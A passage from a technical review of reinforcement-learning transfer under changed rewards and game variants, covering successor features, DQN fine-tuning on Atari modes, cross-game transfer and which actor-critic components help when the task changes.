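where ψπ(s, a), the successor features, is the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect if it takes action a and then follows π. When the reward changes, the agent only has to learn new weights w, which is an ordinary regression problem.

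In the corridor, suppose the two features are entering state 0 and entering state 4. The old policy always moves right. Its successor features are (0, 0.9) for moving right from state 2 and (1, 0) for moving left from state 1. Moving the reward changes w from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so the agent can immediately compute that moving left from state 1 is worth 1. In states 2 and 3, both moves are worth 0 because the old policy would then move right, away from the new reward. If the agent picks at random in those states, its first run from state 2 succeeds with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 for an agent starting from scratch. If it also stored the successor features of a policy that always moves left, it could choose the move with the highest value across both policies and solve the task immediately.

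They tested the idea in a four-room environment where an agent collects objects on its way to a goal. Across 250 tasks of 20,000 steps each, only the rewards for three classes of object changed. The baseline was Q-learning with linear value functions and new random weights for every task. A method that also learned each task from random weights, but used its old Q-functions to choose some of its actions, improved on the baseline's average return by around 100%. Successor features improved on that method's return by more than another 100%. So Q-functions learned for an old reward can help an agent choose actions even where they would be misleading as value estimates. Part of this success comes from the tasks sharing a goal that always gave a reward of 1 and stayed in the same place. No agent in the comparison simply continued training its previous Q-function.

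Values learned under old rewards can also bound the values under a new one. If the corridor gave a reward of 1 at both ends, the value of state 2 couldn't exceed 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, the sum of its best values under the separate rewards. *Provably Efficient Reward Transfer in Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (2025) similarly uses source Q-functions to set upper and lower bounds on the values under a target reward that combines the source rewards. Guaranteed bounds are hard to obtain when the combination isn't linear.

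### A maze with its rewards reversed

Corneil, Gerstner and Brea (2018), in *Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Variational State Tabulation*, ran an experiment similar to the corridor, but with images as input. The agent starts at a random position in a small 3D maze, and the run ends when the agent reaches the end of an arm. Horizontal arms gave a reward of +1 and vertical arms gave −1. After 200,000 steps, they swapped these rewards without changing the maze.

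Their own agent, VaST, is model-based. Its neural network learns to turn images into a limited set of discrete states without using rewards. The agent counts the transitions between these states, keeps separate averages of the rewards, and recomputes its values from both by planning. They compared it with two model-free agents, a DQN with prioritized replay and Neural Episodic Control (NEC), which looks up the values of similar situations in a large memory.

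VaST recovered quickly after the reversal, whether its replay buffer held 100,000 steps or 500,000. Both model-free agents adapted faster with the smaller buffer, perhaps because it discards old rewards sooner. After 100,000 steps on the new reward, the small buffer contains no old rewards, while two thirds of the steps in the large one still have rewards with the wrong sign. Prioritized replay may make this worse, since it replays steps with large errors more often, and outdated rewards keep producing large errors.

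At least part of the slow adaptation was therefore an optimization difficulty caused by the agents' training data, not by what their networks contained at the switch. The experiment doesn't show how much of the delay would remain with correctly relabeled data. It also lacks a baseline of agents trained from scratch on the reversed rewards. The initial learning curves are a rough substitute, but the agents explored far more at that stage, starting with 10,000 random steps.

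### Running forward, running backward

Simulated running robots are another natural test, since the experimenter can change the target direction or speed without changing the body or the ground. The best-known results are in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn and colleagues, 2017). Their method, MAML, trains initial weights so that one or a few updates are enough to learn any task in a set. They tested it on a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", and report that ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning was in some cases worse than starting from random weights.

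The pretrained baseline's failure is evidence about averaging over opposed goals rather than negative transfer from one reward to another, because Finn and colleagues trained one policy on all the tasks together. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) points out that the direction benchmark contains only two tasks, forward and backward, so the policy had already trained on the reward it later had to learn. It received no input indicating which direction would be rewarded. Finn and colleagues explain that a network trained this way tends towards an average of conflicting answers and may learn very little about the domain. The failure also isn't evidence about value functions, because the agents used policy gradients and fitted a simple linear value estimate anew for each task.

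On the cheetah's direction task, the MAML agent's average return was −51 before any update and 293 after one update based on 20 runs of 200 steps. The agent had already trained on both directions. Still, there are policy weights that one update can adapt to either gait, so skill at running doesn't have to be tied to a direction.

*Adaptive Policy Backbone via Shared Network* (2025) uses a stricter design, in which the target reward lies outside the training set. The cheetah trains only on forward speeds between 0 and 3 and must then run backward at a speed of 2.

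Nauman and colleagues also tested agents on new rewards without further training. They varied the target speed of a cheetah, the standing height of a hopping robot and the penalty on a humanoid's movements. All the agents collected their experience while pursuing the original reward. Those trained on that reward alone averaged 0.26 on the alternatives, and those trained on recomputed rewards averaged 0.58. Experience collected for one goal evidently contained much of what other goals required, but standard training didn't extract it. Scores fell as the requested behavior moved further from the original.

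Nauman and colleagues trained agents on one humanoid task for 1 million steps, then fine-tuned them on another for 500,000. The benefit of the recomputed rewards was less consistent here, ranging from −12% to +25% depending on the pair of tasks, even though these agents had already trained on the target rewards. Some pairs also differed in scene layout, with obstacles that the robot couldn't sense. The comparison is between two pretrained agents, so it doesn't show whether either learned faster than it would have from scratch.

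## Fine-tuning deep Q-networks on Atari game variants

Most of the evidence on fine-tuning deep Q-networks comes from Atari 2600 games. These experiments usually include a baseline network trained from scratch, but very few change only the reward.

### Modes and difficulties

Many Atari cartridges held several versions of a game, and the player chose one by setting a mode and a difficulty on the console. The Arcade Learning Environment, the software most researchers use to run these games, supports both settings, and 48 of its games have more than one version. The default is mode 0 at difficulty 0, written m0d0. Game designers made the variants decades ago for human players, so nobody chose the changes to suit a learning algorithm.

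Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, used the default versions of four games and nine variants of them. The games were Breakout, Space Invaders, Freeway and HERO. In Freeway, a chicken scores a point each time it crosses a busy road. In HERO, a character works through a cave to rescue a miner, scoring for killing enemies and clearing obstacles.

| Variant | What is different | Kind of change |
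|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | More and faster vehicles, including buses | Dynamics and appearance |
| Freeway m1d1 | The same, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start | Dynamics and appearance |
| Freeway m4d0 | Some vehicles vary their speed | Dynamics |
| HERO m1d0, m2d0 | Play begins at later, harder levels | Starting point and mazes |
| Breakout m12d0 | Bricks are invisible except for a flash when the ball hits | Observations |
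| Space Invaders m1d0 | The player's shields move from side to side | Dynamics |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | The same, and the player's cannon is wider | Dynamics and appearance |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | Aliens are invisible until the player hits one | Observations |

None of the nine game variants changes what earns points, so these experiments can't show whether a skill is tied to its reward. They test whether a value network can be adapted at all, which should be easier here than with a new goal.

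### Gains on Freeway, losses on HERO

Farebrother and colleagues trained a DQN on each default game for 50 million frames, then used all of its weights, including the output layer's, to start another 50 million frames of training on each variant. The agent chooses an action every five frames, so 50 million frames amount to 10 million actions. The researchers also trained two baselines from scratch on each variant, one for 50 million frames to match the fine-tuning and one for 100 million to match the total. They averaged each score over five random seeds.

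| Variant | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned after regularized pretraining | Scratch, 50M | Scratch, 100M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.2 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.1 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 15.8 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| HERO m1d0 | 82.1 | 496.7 | 4,104.6 | 1,425.2 | 5,026.8 |
| HERO m2d0 | 33.9 | 92.5 | 211.0 | 326.1 | 323.5 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 43.4 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 67.6 | 55.2 |
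| Space Invaders m1d0 | 258.9 | 926.1 | 1,033.5 | 753.6 | 979.7 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 140.4 | 799.4 | 920.0 | 698.5 | 906.9 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 179.0 | 574.1 | 583.0 | 518.0 | 567.7 |

Plain fine-tuning beat the shorter baseline on seven of the nine variants and the longer one on four.

On Freeway m1d0, the fine-tuned agent scored 22.5 and an agent trained from scratch scored 4.8. An untrained chicken rarely gets across heavy traffic, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. The scores from scratch had a standard deviation of 9.3, roughly what you'd get if one run in five learned to cross and the other four scored near zero. Farebrother and colleagues suspect that the pretrained agent did better because it was biased towards moving up, so it met rewards more often and learned faster, much as an agent with optimistic initial values would. This probably explains how the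 agent got started, but not its final score. Repeating the best single action throughout the game scores only 5.0 in this variant, so the fine-tuned agent must also have kept or learned some ability to dodge traffic.

On HERO m1d0, fine-tuning scored lower than training from scratch, with 496.7 against 1,425.2. The agent trained on the default game gets only as far as level 3 or 4, and this variant starts at level 5, in mazes the agent has never seen. The size of the loss is very uncertain, because the scores from scratch had a standard deviation of 1,755.1, larger than their mean, and one or two lucky runs could account for the gap. The loss on HERO m2d0 was smaller but is better evidence of negative transfer. Fine-tuning scored 92.5 there, with a standard deviation of 26.2, and training from scratch scored 326.1, with a standard deviation of 130.4.

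Zero-shot scores on the three Space Invaders variants were a poor guide to the results of fine-tuning. Before further training, the default agent scored 258.9, 140.4 and 179.0, while repeating one action scores 192.6, 180.9 and 174.6. These scores suggest that the agent had kept almost nothing, yet fine-tuning it then beat the scratch baseline on all three variants. The network had therefore kept something useful that did not show in its initial play.

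Longer training on the default game could also make the policy worse on variants. Farebrother and colleagues tested their Freeway agent on the variants every 500,000 frames. On the two with heavier traffic, its score rose and then fell, even as it kept improving on the default game.

### Regularized pretraining

That rise and fall looks like overfitting, so Farebrother and colleagues tried two standard remedies from supervised learning during training on the default game. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each update (5% in the convolutional layers, which process the image, and 10% in the next layer), so that no estimate depends on a few units. L2 regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the DQN loss:

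L(θ) = L_DQN(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

with λ = 0.0001.

The regularized agents were worse at the game they trained on. After 50 million frames they scored 6,505.9 on default HERO, against 9,034.4 without regularization, and 34.1 on default Breakout, against 72.5. But fine-tuning them gave higher scores than fine-tuning the unregularized agents on all nine variants. On HERO m1d0 the fine-tuned score was 4,104.6 with regularization and 496.7 without, while the shorter baseline trained from scratch scored 1,425.2. So agents could learn something from the early levels of HERO that was useful later on, but ordinary training on those levels produced a network that couldn't make use of it.

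It's harder to say why regularization helped. Farebrother and colleagues believe it produced more general features. Rusu and colleagues suspect that a network whose weights stay closer to their random starting values may be easier to retrain, regardless of its features. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also lacks a useful control, since the agents trained from scratch on the variants had no regularization. Freeway is the weakest test of the four, because Farebrother and colleagues chose the regularization strength partly by looking at zero-shot scores on its variants.

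Fine-tuning's advantage shrinks when the comparison includes source training. Compared with agents trained from scratch for 100 million frames, regularized fine-tuning scored higher on six variants and lower on three, including HERO m1d0, where the scratch agent reached 5,026.8.

*Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. It adds a term to the DQN loss that discourages the network from representing different states in similar ways. This can slow the original training, but a simple linear Q-learner could then learn from the network's features, even on Atari games. This shows that another learner can use the features, but not that they would work for a new reward.

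### Which layers carried the benefit

The DQN in these experiments has three convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, the last of which is the output layer. Farebrother and colleagues also fine-tuned networks that kept only some of the regularized layers and started the rest from random weights. They had thought relearning the final layers might help, since action values depend on the version of the game. These are the scores after 50 million frames on six of the variants, with the baseline trained from scratch for comparison.

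| Variant | Convolutional layers only | All but the output layer | Whole network | Scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.7 | 4.9 | 25.4 | 4.8 |
| HERO m1d0 | 1,949.1 | 3,085.3 | 4,104.6 | 1,425.2 |
| HERO m2d0 | 455.2 | 307.6 | 211.0 | 326.1 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 63.7 | 89.1 | 96.1 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 836.3 | 883.4 | 920.0 | 698.5 |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 581.0 | 586.7 | 583.0 | 518.0 |

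"Generalization and Regularization in DQN" concludes that keeping the whole network is consistently better than keeping only the convolutional layers. It did better on eight of the nine variants, but the layers responsible for the benefit differed between games. On Freeway m1d0, keeping only the convolutional layers gave no gain over training from scratch, and neither did keeping every layer below the output. The gain required the output layer, which fits the idea of a bias towards moving up. In Space Invaders, the convolutional layers alone supplied between 62% and 97% of the gain, depending on the variant, so most of what transferred there seems to have been visual features.

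HERO m2d0 is the exception. The fewer layers the agent kept, the better it did, and only the agent that kept just the convolutional layers beat the scratch baseline. The upper layers had apparently learned responses to the first levels that interfered later, while the visual features were useful or at least harmless. Scores vary a lot between runs, so the advantage over scratch could be luck, but the gap between 455.2 and 211.0 is less likely to be. HERO m1d0 showed the same reversed order after only 10 million frames, with 405.1 for the convolutional layers, 350.3 for all but the output layer and 322.5 for the whole network. By 50 million frames the whole network was far ahead, so layers that slow an agent down at first can still help it later.

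### Seventy-two versions of three games

Rusu and colleagues used all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. Their agent was Rainbow-IQN, a descendant of DQN that learns the distribution of possible returns instead of only their average and adds prioritized replay, among other improvements. They trained one agent on each version for 200 million environment steps to serve as a reference. They then fine-tuned the three agents trained on the default versions on the other 69 versions for 10 million steps each, and trained agents from scratch for the same number of steps.

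Fine-tuned agents beat agents trained from scratch with the same budget on 67 of the 69 variants. One exception was a Freeway variant with dense traffic and harsher collisions, where the fine-tuned agent scored 0. The following rows illustrate how much the results varied.

| Version | Zero-shot | Scratch, 10M | Fine-tuned, 10M | Specialist, 200M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, wider cannon | 106 | 315 | 1,499 | 1,939 |
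| Space Invaders, moving shields | 427 | 245 | 8,950 | 1,656 |
| Space Invaders, default game again | 2,168 | 327 | 33,090 | 2,168 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 22 | 6 | 70 | 247 |
| Freeway, thicker traffic | 0.4 | 5.9 | 23.6 | 25.8 |

Widening the cannon, which made it easier for the aliens to hit, cut the default agent's score from 2,168 to 106. After 10 million steps of fine-tuning, the score rose to 1,499, nearly five times that of an agent trained from scratch. As in Farebrother's experiment, the policy failed immediately, but the network had still learned a great deal that was useful for further training.

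The variant with invisible bricks was harder for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned agent scored 70, compared with 6 for the agent trained from scratch, but this was far below the specialist's 247. The specialist did almost as well as it would have with visible bricks, so the variant itself was learnable.

The third row is a useful control. When Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned the Space Invaders agent on the same game it had trained on, its score rose from 2,168 to 33,090. The only changes were further training and a new search over settings such as the learning rate. The specialists had probably stopped improving well short of what the algorithm could reach, so the 8,950 with moving shields, five times the specialist's score, needn't mean that the default game is better preparation than the variant itself.

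Changes also hurt performance more in combination than their separate effects would suggest. Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance, a statistical method for dividing differences in scores among their possible causes, and found significant interactions between the changes in all three games. For many variants, another specialist did better zero-shot than the one trained on the default game. In every game, a specialist picked at random from the three best trained on other variants scored a median of more than 40% of what the variant's own specialist scored.

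### Timed Breakout

Timed Breakout is, in one respect, the variant that comes closest to testing transfer to a new reward. In the standard game the player must clear two walls of bricks while losing as few balls as possible, whereas the timed game requires clearing one wall as fast as possible, however many balls it takes. The ball and paddle behave exactly as before, and the only change to the screen is that it shows the time in place of the score.

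In four of the eight timed variants, the default agent, with no further training, beat the specialist that had trained on the variant for 200 million steps. In the simplest variant, it scored 117 against the specialist's 72. But in all four, agents trained from scratch for only 10 million steps also beat the specialist. Long training on the timed game had evidently gone wrong (Rusu and colleagues call the low scores their most surprising result), so the default agent's wins are little evidence that skill at Breakout transfers to new rules.

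The 10-million-step agents are a fairer comparison. In the two of these four variants with a normal-width paddle, the default agent scored 117 against 82 and 107 against 71. In the two with a narrower paddle, it scored lower, with 63 against 76 and 63 against 70. So the old policy carried over to the timed game, except where the paddle had also changed.

The agent's reward may not have changed. "As fast as possible" is an instruction to human players, whereas the agent learns only from the points the emulator awards. If each brick still scores points, the agent's task is nearly the same as before. Rusu and colleagues also clip every reward to lie between −1 and 1, as is usual for DQN, so changing how many points a brick is worth wouldn't affect their agent, though changing which events score points would.

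### Between different games

Moving an agent from one game to another changes the scoring, the physics and the look of the screen all at once. Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) reported an early positive result in *Actor-Mimic*. They trained one network to imitate several DQNs, each an expert at a different game, and used its weights as the starting point for learning new games. This sped up learning on some of them. Unlike the agents discussed so far, this network was pretrained on many games.

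Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, started from networks each trained on a single game, using ten games for each of two algorithms: Double DQN, which corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate values, and DQV, which learns a state-value function alongside the Q-function. They gave each network a new output layer with random weights and fine-tuned it on the other games. To measure transfer, they took the difference in area under the learning curve between the fine-tuned agent and an agent trained from scratch, then divided it by the area for the agent trained from scratch.

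The ratio was positive for only 28 of the 90 pairs with DQV and 35 of the 90 with Double DQN, and many of the Double DQN values were close to zero. Transfer was no better between similar-looking games. Ms. Pacman and Bank Heist are both maze games, but with DQV the ratio was −0.985 from Ms. Pacman to Bank Heist and −0.089 in the other direction. Transfer also depended on the algorithm. All nine source games helped DQV learn Fishing Derby, but with Double DQN the ratios for that target were scattered around zero.

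The ratio can't fall below −1 in games where scores can't be negative. Every value below −1 comes from Pong or Boxing, where a losing player's score is negative, so figures such as −3.083 (from Fishing Derby to Pong) exaggerate the harm. The number of positive results is more reliable than the average result, though even the sign can be misleading if the total for the agent trained from scratch is negative.

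Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, obtained more encouraging results for DQN. They moved agents between Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong, including with new output layers, and compared DQN with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used on-policy actor-critic method. Over the first 20 million steps on the new game, pretraining helped DQN somewhat, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse than when trained from scratch. Transfer with DQN worked best from Space Invaders to Breakout and clearly failed from Space Invaders to Pong.

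Halvagal and colleagues attribute the difference in transfer between DQN and PPO to which situations each method trains a network to represent similarly. They trained two networks, identical except for their output layers, to navigate a maze and compared the internal activity for different positions. The DQN network responded similarly to positions that a symmetry of the maze makes equivalent, such as mirror images. The PPO network responded similarly to positions that called for the same action. To check that DQN's use of replay didn't cause this, they trained an on-policy method that learns values, and its network resembled DQN's. A symmetry of the screen might still hold in the next game, whereas the right action for a given position will probably change. The explanation fits the results, since the mirror axis is the same in Space Invaders and Breakout but different in Pong. However, it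 rests on three games with three seeds each, and Halvagal and colleagues describe the link with transfer as a correlation.

### Changes that people hardly notice

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2018) made small visual changes to Breakout and left its rules and physics alone. A trained actor-critic agent failed completely on the altered game, and fine-tuning it took longer than training a new agent. Training a separate network to translate images of the altered game back into images of the original, so that the old policy could play from them, worked much better. The translator contained no information about reward, so the old network must still have had the skill, and fine-tuning was a poor way to recover it. This is the clearest case of an optimization difficulty among the Atari results.

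*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a large collection of altered games, made by overwriting values in the console's memory while a game runs. Agents trained on the altered games could learn them, but agents trained on the originals did worse after slight changes. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the test to 17 games and about 30 alterations, most meant to make the game easier. In one version of Freeway, for example, the cars stand still. Every type of agent they tested, including DQN, several of its descendants and PPO, did worse on average. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep networks, still lost more than half of its performance on 10 of 15 selected games. People who had practised the originals for 10 to 15 minutes did better on the altered version than on the original in 13 of the same 15 games.

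Pong shows how a learned skill can fail. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so its position indicates the ball's height. Earlier work had shown that agents learn to rely on this cue. Blüml and colleagues remove it by making the opponent stand still while the ball approaches the agent, but returning the ball is no harder. The reward is unchanged, so the skill fails because it is too narrow, not because it is specific to one goal.

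Blüml and colleagues tested only zero-shot performance. In experiments by Farebrother's and Rusu's groups, agents with equally poor initial scores often went on to learn faster than agents trained from scratch, so the zero-shot failures don't show that the networks held nothing reusable. One of the altered games, a version of Bank Heist, does change the reward. Robbing a bank gives a larger reward, but police cars also chase the player constantly, so the results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

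### Why the results differ

These studies' results differ partly because of the length of training. On Space Invaders with moving shields, Farebrother's fine-tuned agent scored three times as much as the agent trained from scratch after 10 million frames (617.8 against 203.6), but only 1.2 times as much after 50 million. Rusu and colleagues stopped at 10 million, which favours pretrained agents.

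The study used the three best-selling of Farebrother's four games and left out HERO, the only one where plain fine-tuning had ended below the baseline trained from scratch. With HERO included, the success rate might have been lower than 67 out of 69.

When fine-tuning on each variant, Rusu and colleagues also tried 18 combinations of learning rate and gradient clipping (a limit on the size of an update) with two seeds each, and reported the average of the best three agents. They acknowledged that this can inflate scores but considered poorly chosen settings a greater risk. Farebrother and colleagues used the same settings throughout and averaged all five runs. Rusu and colleagues also filled the replay buffer with 500,000 steps before the first update, during which the agent moved from random actions to its own trained behaviour. This may have protected the old skills. In *Continual World*,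 where updates began on random data alone, agents had trouble relearning even the same task.

Transfer also depends on the learning algorithm, as the contrasts between DQV and Double DQN and between DQN and PPO show, and on the design of the network. *A Controlled Study of Double DQN and Dueling DQN Under Cross-Environment Transfer* (2026) moved the hidden layers of two agents from a pole-balancing task to a simulated moon landing and kept them frozen for the first 100 episodes. The Double DQN agent learned to land, with episode rewards around +200. The dueling network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, failed to learn the task, with rewards around −150.

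Farebrother's and Rusu's groups could keep the output layer because their agents always chose from the same 18 joystick actions, but Sabatelli and Geurts replaced it every time. In Farebrother's layer experiments, replacing only the output layer lowered the score on Freeway m1d0 from 25.4 to 4.9 and on HERO m1d0 from 4,104.6 to 3,085.3. Replacing the output layer may therefore cause some of the poor transfer between different games. A new layer starts with random action values, and its early errors also train the layers below it, which may damage features that the new game could have used.

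## Which parts of an actor-critic agent carry over

A DQN is one network, so someone fine-tuning it can choose only which layers to keep. An actor-critic agent has two networks, and off-policy versions such as soft actor-critic also have a replay buffer and usually start with a period of random exploration. When the reward changes, an experimenter can keep or replace each of these parts separately to test which ones affect transfer.

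Suppose a robot arm has learned to push a puck to the left and must now push it to the right. Its actor already moves the gripper to the puck, but then pushes the wrong way. The critic's hidden layers may have learned how the gripper and the puck move together, but its value estimates are for the old reward and would train the actor to keep pushing left. A new critic's estimates are random at first, and training on them can make the actor lose its ability to reach the puck. The transitions in the replay buffer still describe the physics correctly, but their rewards are for the old task. The old policy could help exploration if it brings the gripper to the puck more often than random actions would.

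In soft actor-critic, the critic may matter more than the actor because training moves the actor towards a policy that the critic's values determine. Training could therefore rebuild a lost actor from the critic, but the actor alone doesn't contain the critic's values.

### One component at a time

In their 2022 follow-up to *Continual World*, Wołczyk and colleagues measured these contributions separately. They trained soft actor-critic agents on all 100 ordered pairs of the ten robot-arm tasks, with ten random seeds for each pair. When the task changed, they kept one component and reset the others. To keep the exploration policy, they let the old actor choose the first 10,000 actions on the second task instead of choosing them at random. The actor and the critic were separate networks, each with four hidden layers and an output head. By default, each task had its own head.

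As before, most pairs of tasks differ in their objects as well as their reward. The agent observes 12 numbers that give the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects, so a number that described a hammer's position in the first task might describe a window handle's position in the second.

| Carried over | Average forward transfer | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 | 30 | 5 |
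| Critic | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| Exploration policy | 0.09 | 28 | 9 |
| Actor and critic | 0.27 | 58 | 4 |
| Actor and exploration policy | 0.16 | 39 | 3 |
| Critic and exploration policy | 0.30 | 64 | 2 |
| All three | 0.35 | 70 | 1 |

A pair counts as helped or harmed only if its 90% confidence interval excludes zero. About five pairs would look harmed by chance even if the component had no effect, so the table contains little evidence of real harm.

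The critic contributed more than the actor and the exploration policy together. The contributions are almost exactly additive (0.06 + 0.20 + 0.09 = 0.35), and summing them predicts the result for every combination in the table to within 5%. Wołczyk and colleagues found this surprising and had no explanation. The actor and the critic train each other, so one might expect a trained actor to contribute more, or less, when paired with a trained critic.

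They also report averages that leave out the ten pairs in which the task stayed the same. From these one can work out the average for those ten to within about 0.1. An old exploration policy was worth about 0.36 on the same task and 0.06 on a different one, as one would expect of a policy that can already do the task. For the critic the figures are about 0.29 and 0.19, so a critic trained on the same task was at most moderately more useful than one trained on another.

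Much of the critic's benefit therefore doesn't depend on having trained on the right reward or the right objects. The critic may have learned how the arm moves, or how to value the reaching and grasping that many of the tasks share. Already trained weights may also be easier to train further, whatever they encode. Testing a critic trained on meaningless rewards in the same environment would help separate these explanations.

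In two smaller tests, keeping the optimizer's running statistics made almost no difference (0.02), and exploring with the old policy helped only when done briefly. Forward transfer was 0.13 when the old policy acted for the first 5,000 steps, but zero when it acted for the first 50,000, which harmed 44 pairs.

### Replacing the heads

Wołczyk and colleagues also compared agents that got a new head for the second task with agents that kept the old one. A new head was better for the critic (0.20 against 0.15) and worse for the actor (0.06 against 0.12).

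The critic's result fits the corridor example, where old values acted like a leftover reward that penalized the agent for leaving the old goal. The critic's head turns its features into those values, so replacing the head removes the old values but keeps the features. The number of harmed pairs was 5 with a new head and 19 with the old one. If the critic helped mainly by teaching the new actor the old policy, keeping the old head should have been an advantage, so the useful part seems to be in the body.

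The actor's head turns features into gripper movements. Many of these movements are still correct for a new task, because the arm usually has to reach for something first.

These differences are small, and in both cases the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The advantage of keeping the actor's head shrinks to 0.02 when the agent also keeps its critic. The critic's head may hold much of what is specific to the old task, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the objects.

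Another possible explanation is that resets restore a network's ability to learn, which would help even if the task had not changed. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that in soft actor-critic this ability matters more in the critic than in the actor. However, *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports that layer resets and several ways of regularizing the critic did little to improve the performance of soft actor-critic agents with small actors.

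### Freezing the critic's body

When Wołczyk and colleagues froze the critic's body and trained a new head on top, the agents barely learned anything. Forward transfer averaged −1.29 and was negative in all 100 pairs. Reusing features this way is common in image recognition, and it should have been enough here if the critic's body held features that suit many rewards.

Those 100 pairs include the ten in which the task stayed the same. The frozen features failed even on these, so their failure isn't evidence that they were tied to the original reward. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that freezing increases the critic's errors and also hinders the actor that learns from it. Using a new actor in this test may have made things worse, because a critic has to estimate what the current actor will achieve, and features trained alongside a skilled actor may be unable to represent the values of an unskilled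 one.

They then froze only some of the four hidden layers, which are numbered from the input. The same-task column is again calculated from their averages and is accurate to about 0.1.

| Frozen layers | Different tasks | Same task | Pairs helped | Pairs harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.3 | 54 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 33 | 27 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | −0.29 | −0.2 | 14 | 65 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.42 | 0.2 | 18 | 63 |
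| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.87 | −0.4 | 0 | 92 |
| All four | −1.30 | −1.2 | 0 | 100 |

Freezing the first two layers did far more damage than freezing the last two. This is the opposite of what one would expect from image recognition, where early layers tend to be the most general. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the critic learns abstract skills that need new connections in the early layers.

Freezing the first two layers left some positive transfer in the same-task column but was very harmful when the task was different. These layers process the object positions, which belong to other objects in a new task. A simpler explanation may be that the layers had to adapt to the new objects, whatever the reward. If so, freezing them would do less harm when only the reward changes, but none of the pairs tests this.

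### Holding the critic to its old values

A less restrictive way to preserve a critic is to let its weights change but penalize changes in its output. In behavioural cloning, the experimenter stores states from the old task with the networks' outputs for them, and penalizes drift from those outputs during later training. Keeping the replay buffer has a related effect, because the agent keeps training on old steps with old rewards. Wołczyk and colleagues added these methods to agents that already kept their actor, critic and exploration policy.

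| Added | Different tasks | Same task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | 0.6 |
| Cloning of the actor | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| Cloning of the actor and critic | −0.12 | 0.7 |
| Old replay buffer | −0.71 | 0.5 |

Holding the critic to its old outputs did no harm when the task stayed the same, but removed all the benefit when the task changed. The old values were therefore specific to the task, and the critic couldn't both preserve them and learn new ones quickly. Cloning only the actor did no harm in either case.

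Another possible cause of the replay buffer's result is that old steps outnumber new ones. If the agent samples uniformly from a buffer with a million old steps, then after 100,000 steps on the new task only one sample in eleven comes from that task. If only the reward had changed, relabelling the old steps with the new reward would avoid this.

The best use of the old critic in these experiments was to start from its weights, replace its head and let everything change.

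### Networks reused under a moving reward

In *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, Meier and Mujika (2022) provide a test in which the environment stays the same and only the reward changes. They train an agent on a long series of rewards, each computed from an observation by a small neural network. Once the agent can collect one reward, they retrain the reward network to give less for the states the agent now visits and more for states it reaches by acting randomly from there, so the reward moves a little further away each time.

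They carry three things from one reward to the next:

- The new agent keeps the whole value network.
- It keeps the policy network, but with the weights of the last layer set to zero, so that all actions start out equally likely.
- The old policy acts for a random number of steps at the start of each episode, which takes the agent close to the new reward.

One test used a 32-by-32 maze with a danger zone that sends the agent back to the start. An agent moving at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ episodes on average to reach the far corner. Meier and Mujika took the rewards from an earlier run of their method, trained new agents on them in order, and removed one mechanism at a time. Agents with all three mechanisms always found every reward. Agents without the policy features failed after an average of 29 rewards. Removing the old value network or the guiding policy instead lowered that average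 to 19 in each case.

As in Wołczyk's experiment, losing the critic did more harm than losing the actor. But there were only three runs of each kind, with standard deviations of around ten rewards, so the ranking could easily be luck. The robot experiments don't resolve whether it was. In them, Meier and Mujika scored the best of 50 learned skills on the environment's own reward for running, a reward the agents had not trained on.

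| | Both networks reused | No value reuse | No policy reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,506 | 2,246 | 1,731 |
| Humanoid | 9,092 | 7,357 | 8,906 |

The value network mattered more for the humanoid, and the policy mattered more for the ant. Each variant also generated its own series of rewards, so these scores measure the whole process of finding skills, not just transfer.

Meier and Mujika keep the critic's head and clear the actor's, the opposite of what worked best for Wołczyk and colleagues. The difference makes sense because each new reward is close to the last one, so the old values still steer the agent in roughly the right direction. In the corridor, they steered it the wrong way. Keeping the actor's head is a problem because a policy at the end of training can be almost deterministic, which slows or stops learning of the next reward. Soft actor-critic may suffer less from this because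 it has a bonus for randomness.

The robot experiments also used half the learning rate for the bodies of both networks, which was found to preserve more knowledge from the previous skill. This is a compromise between freezing the bodies and training them at the full rate. Even with this reuse, most of the computing time went into learning a policy for each new reward.

### What the actor and the critic encode

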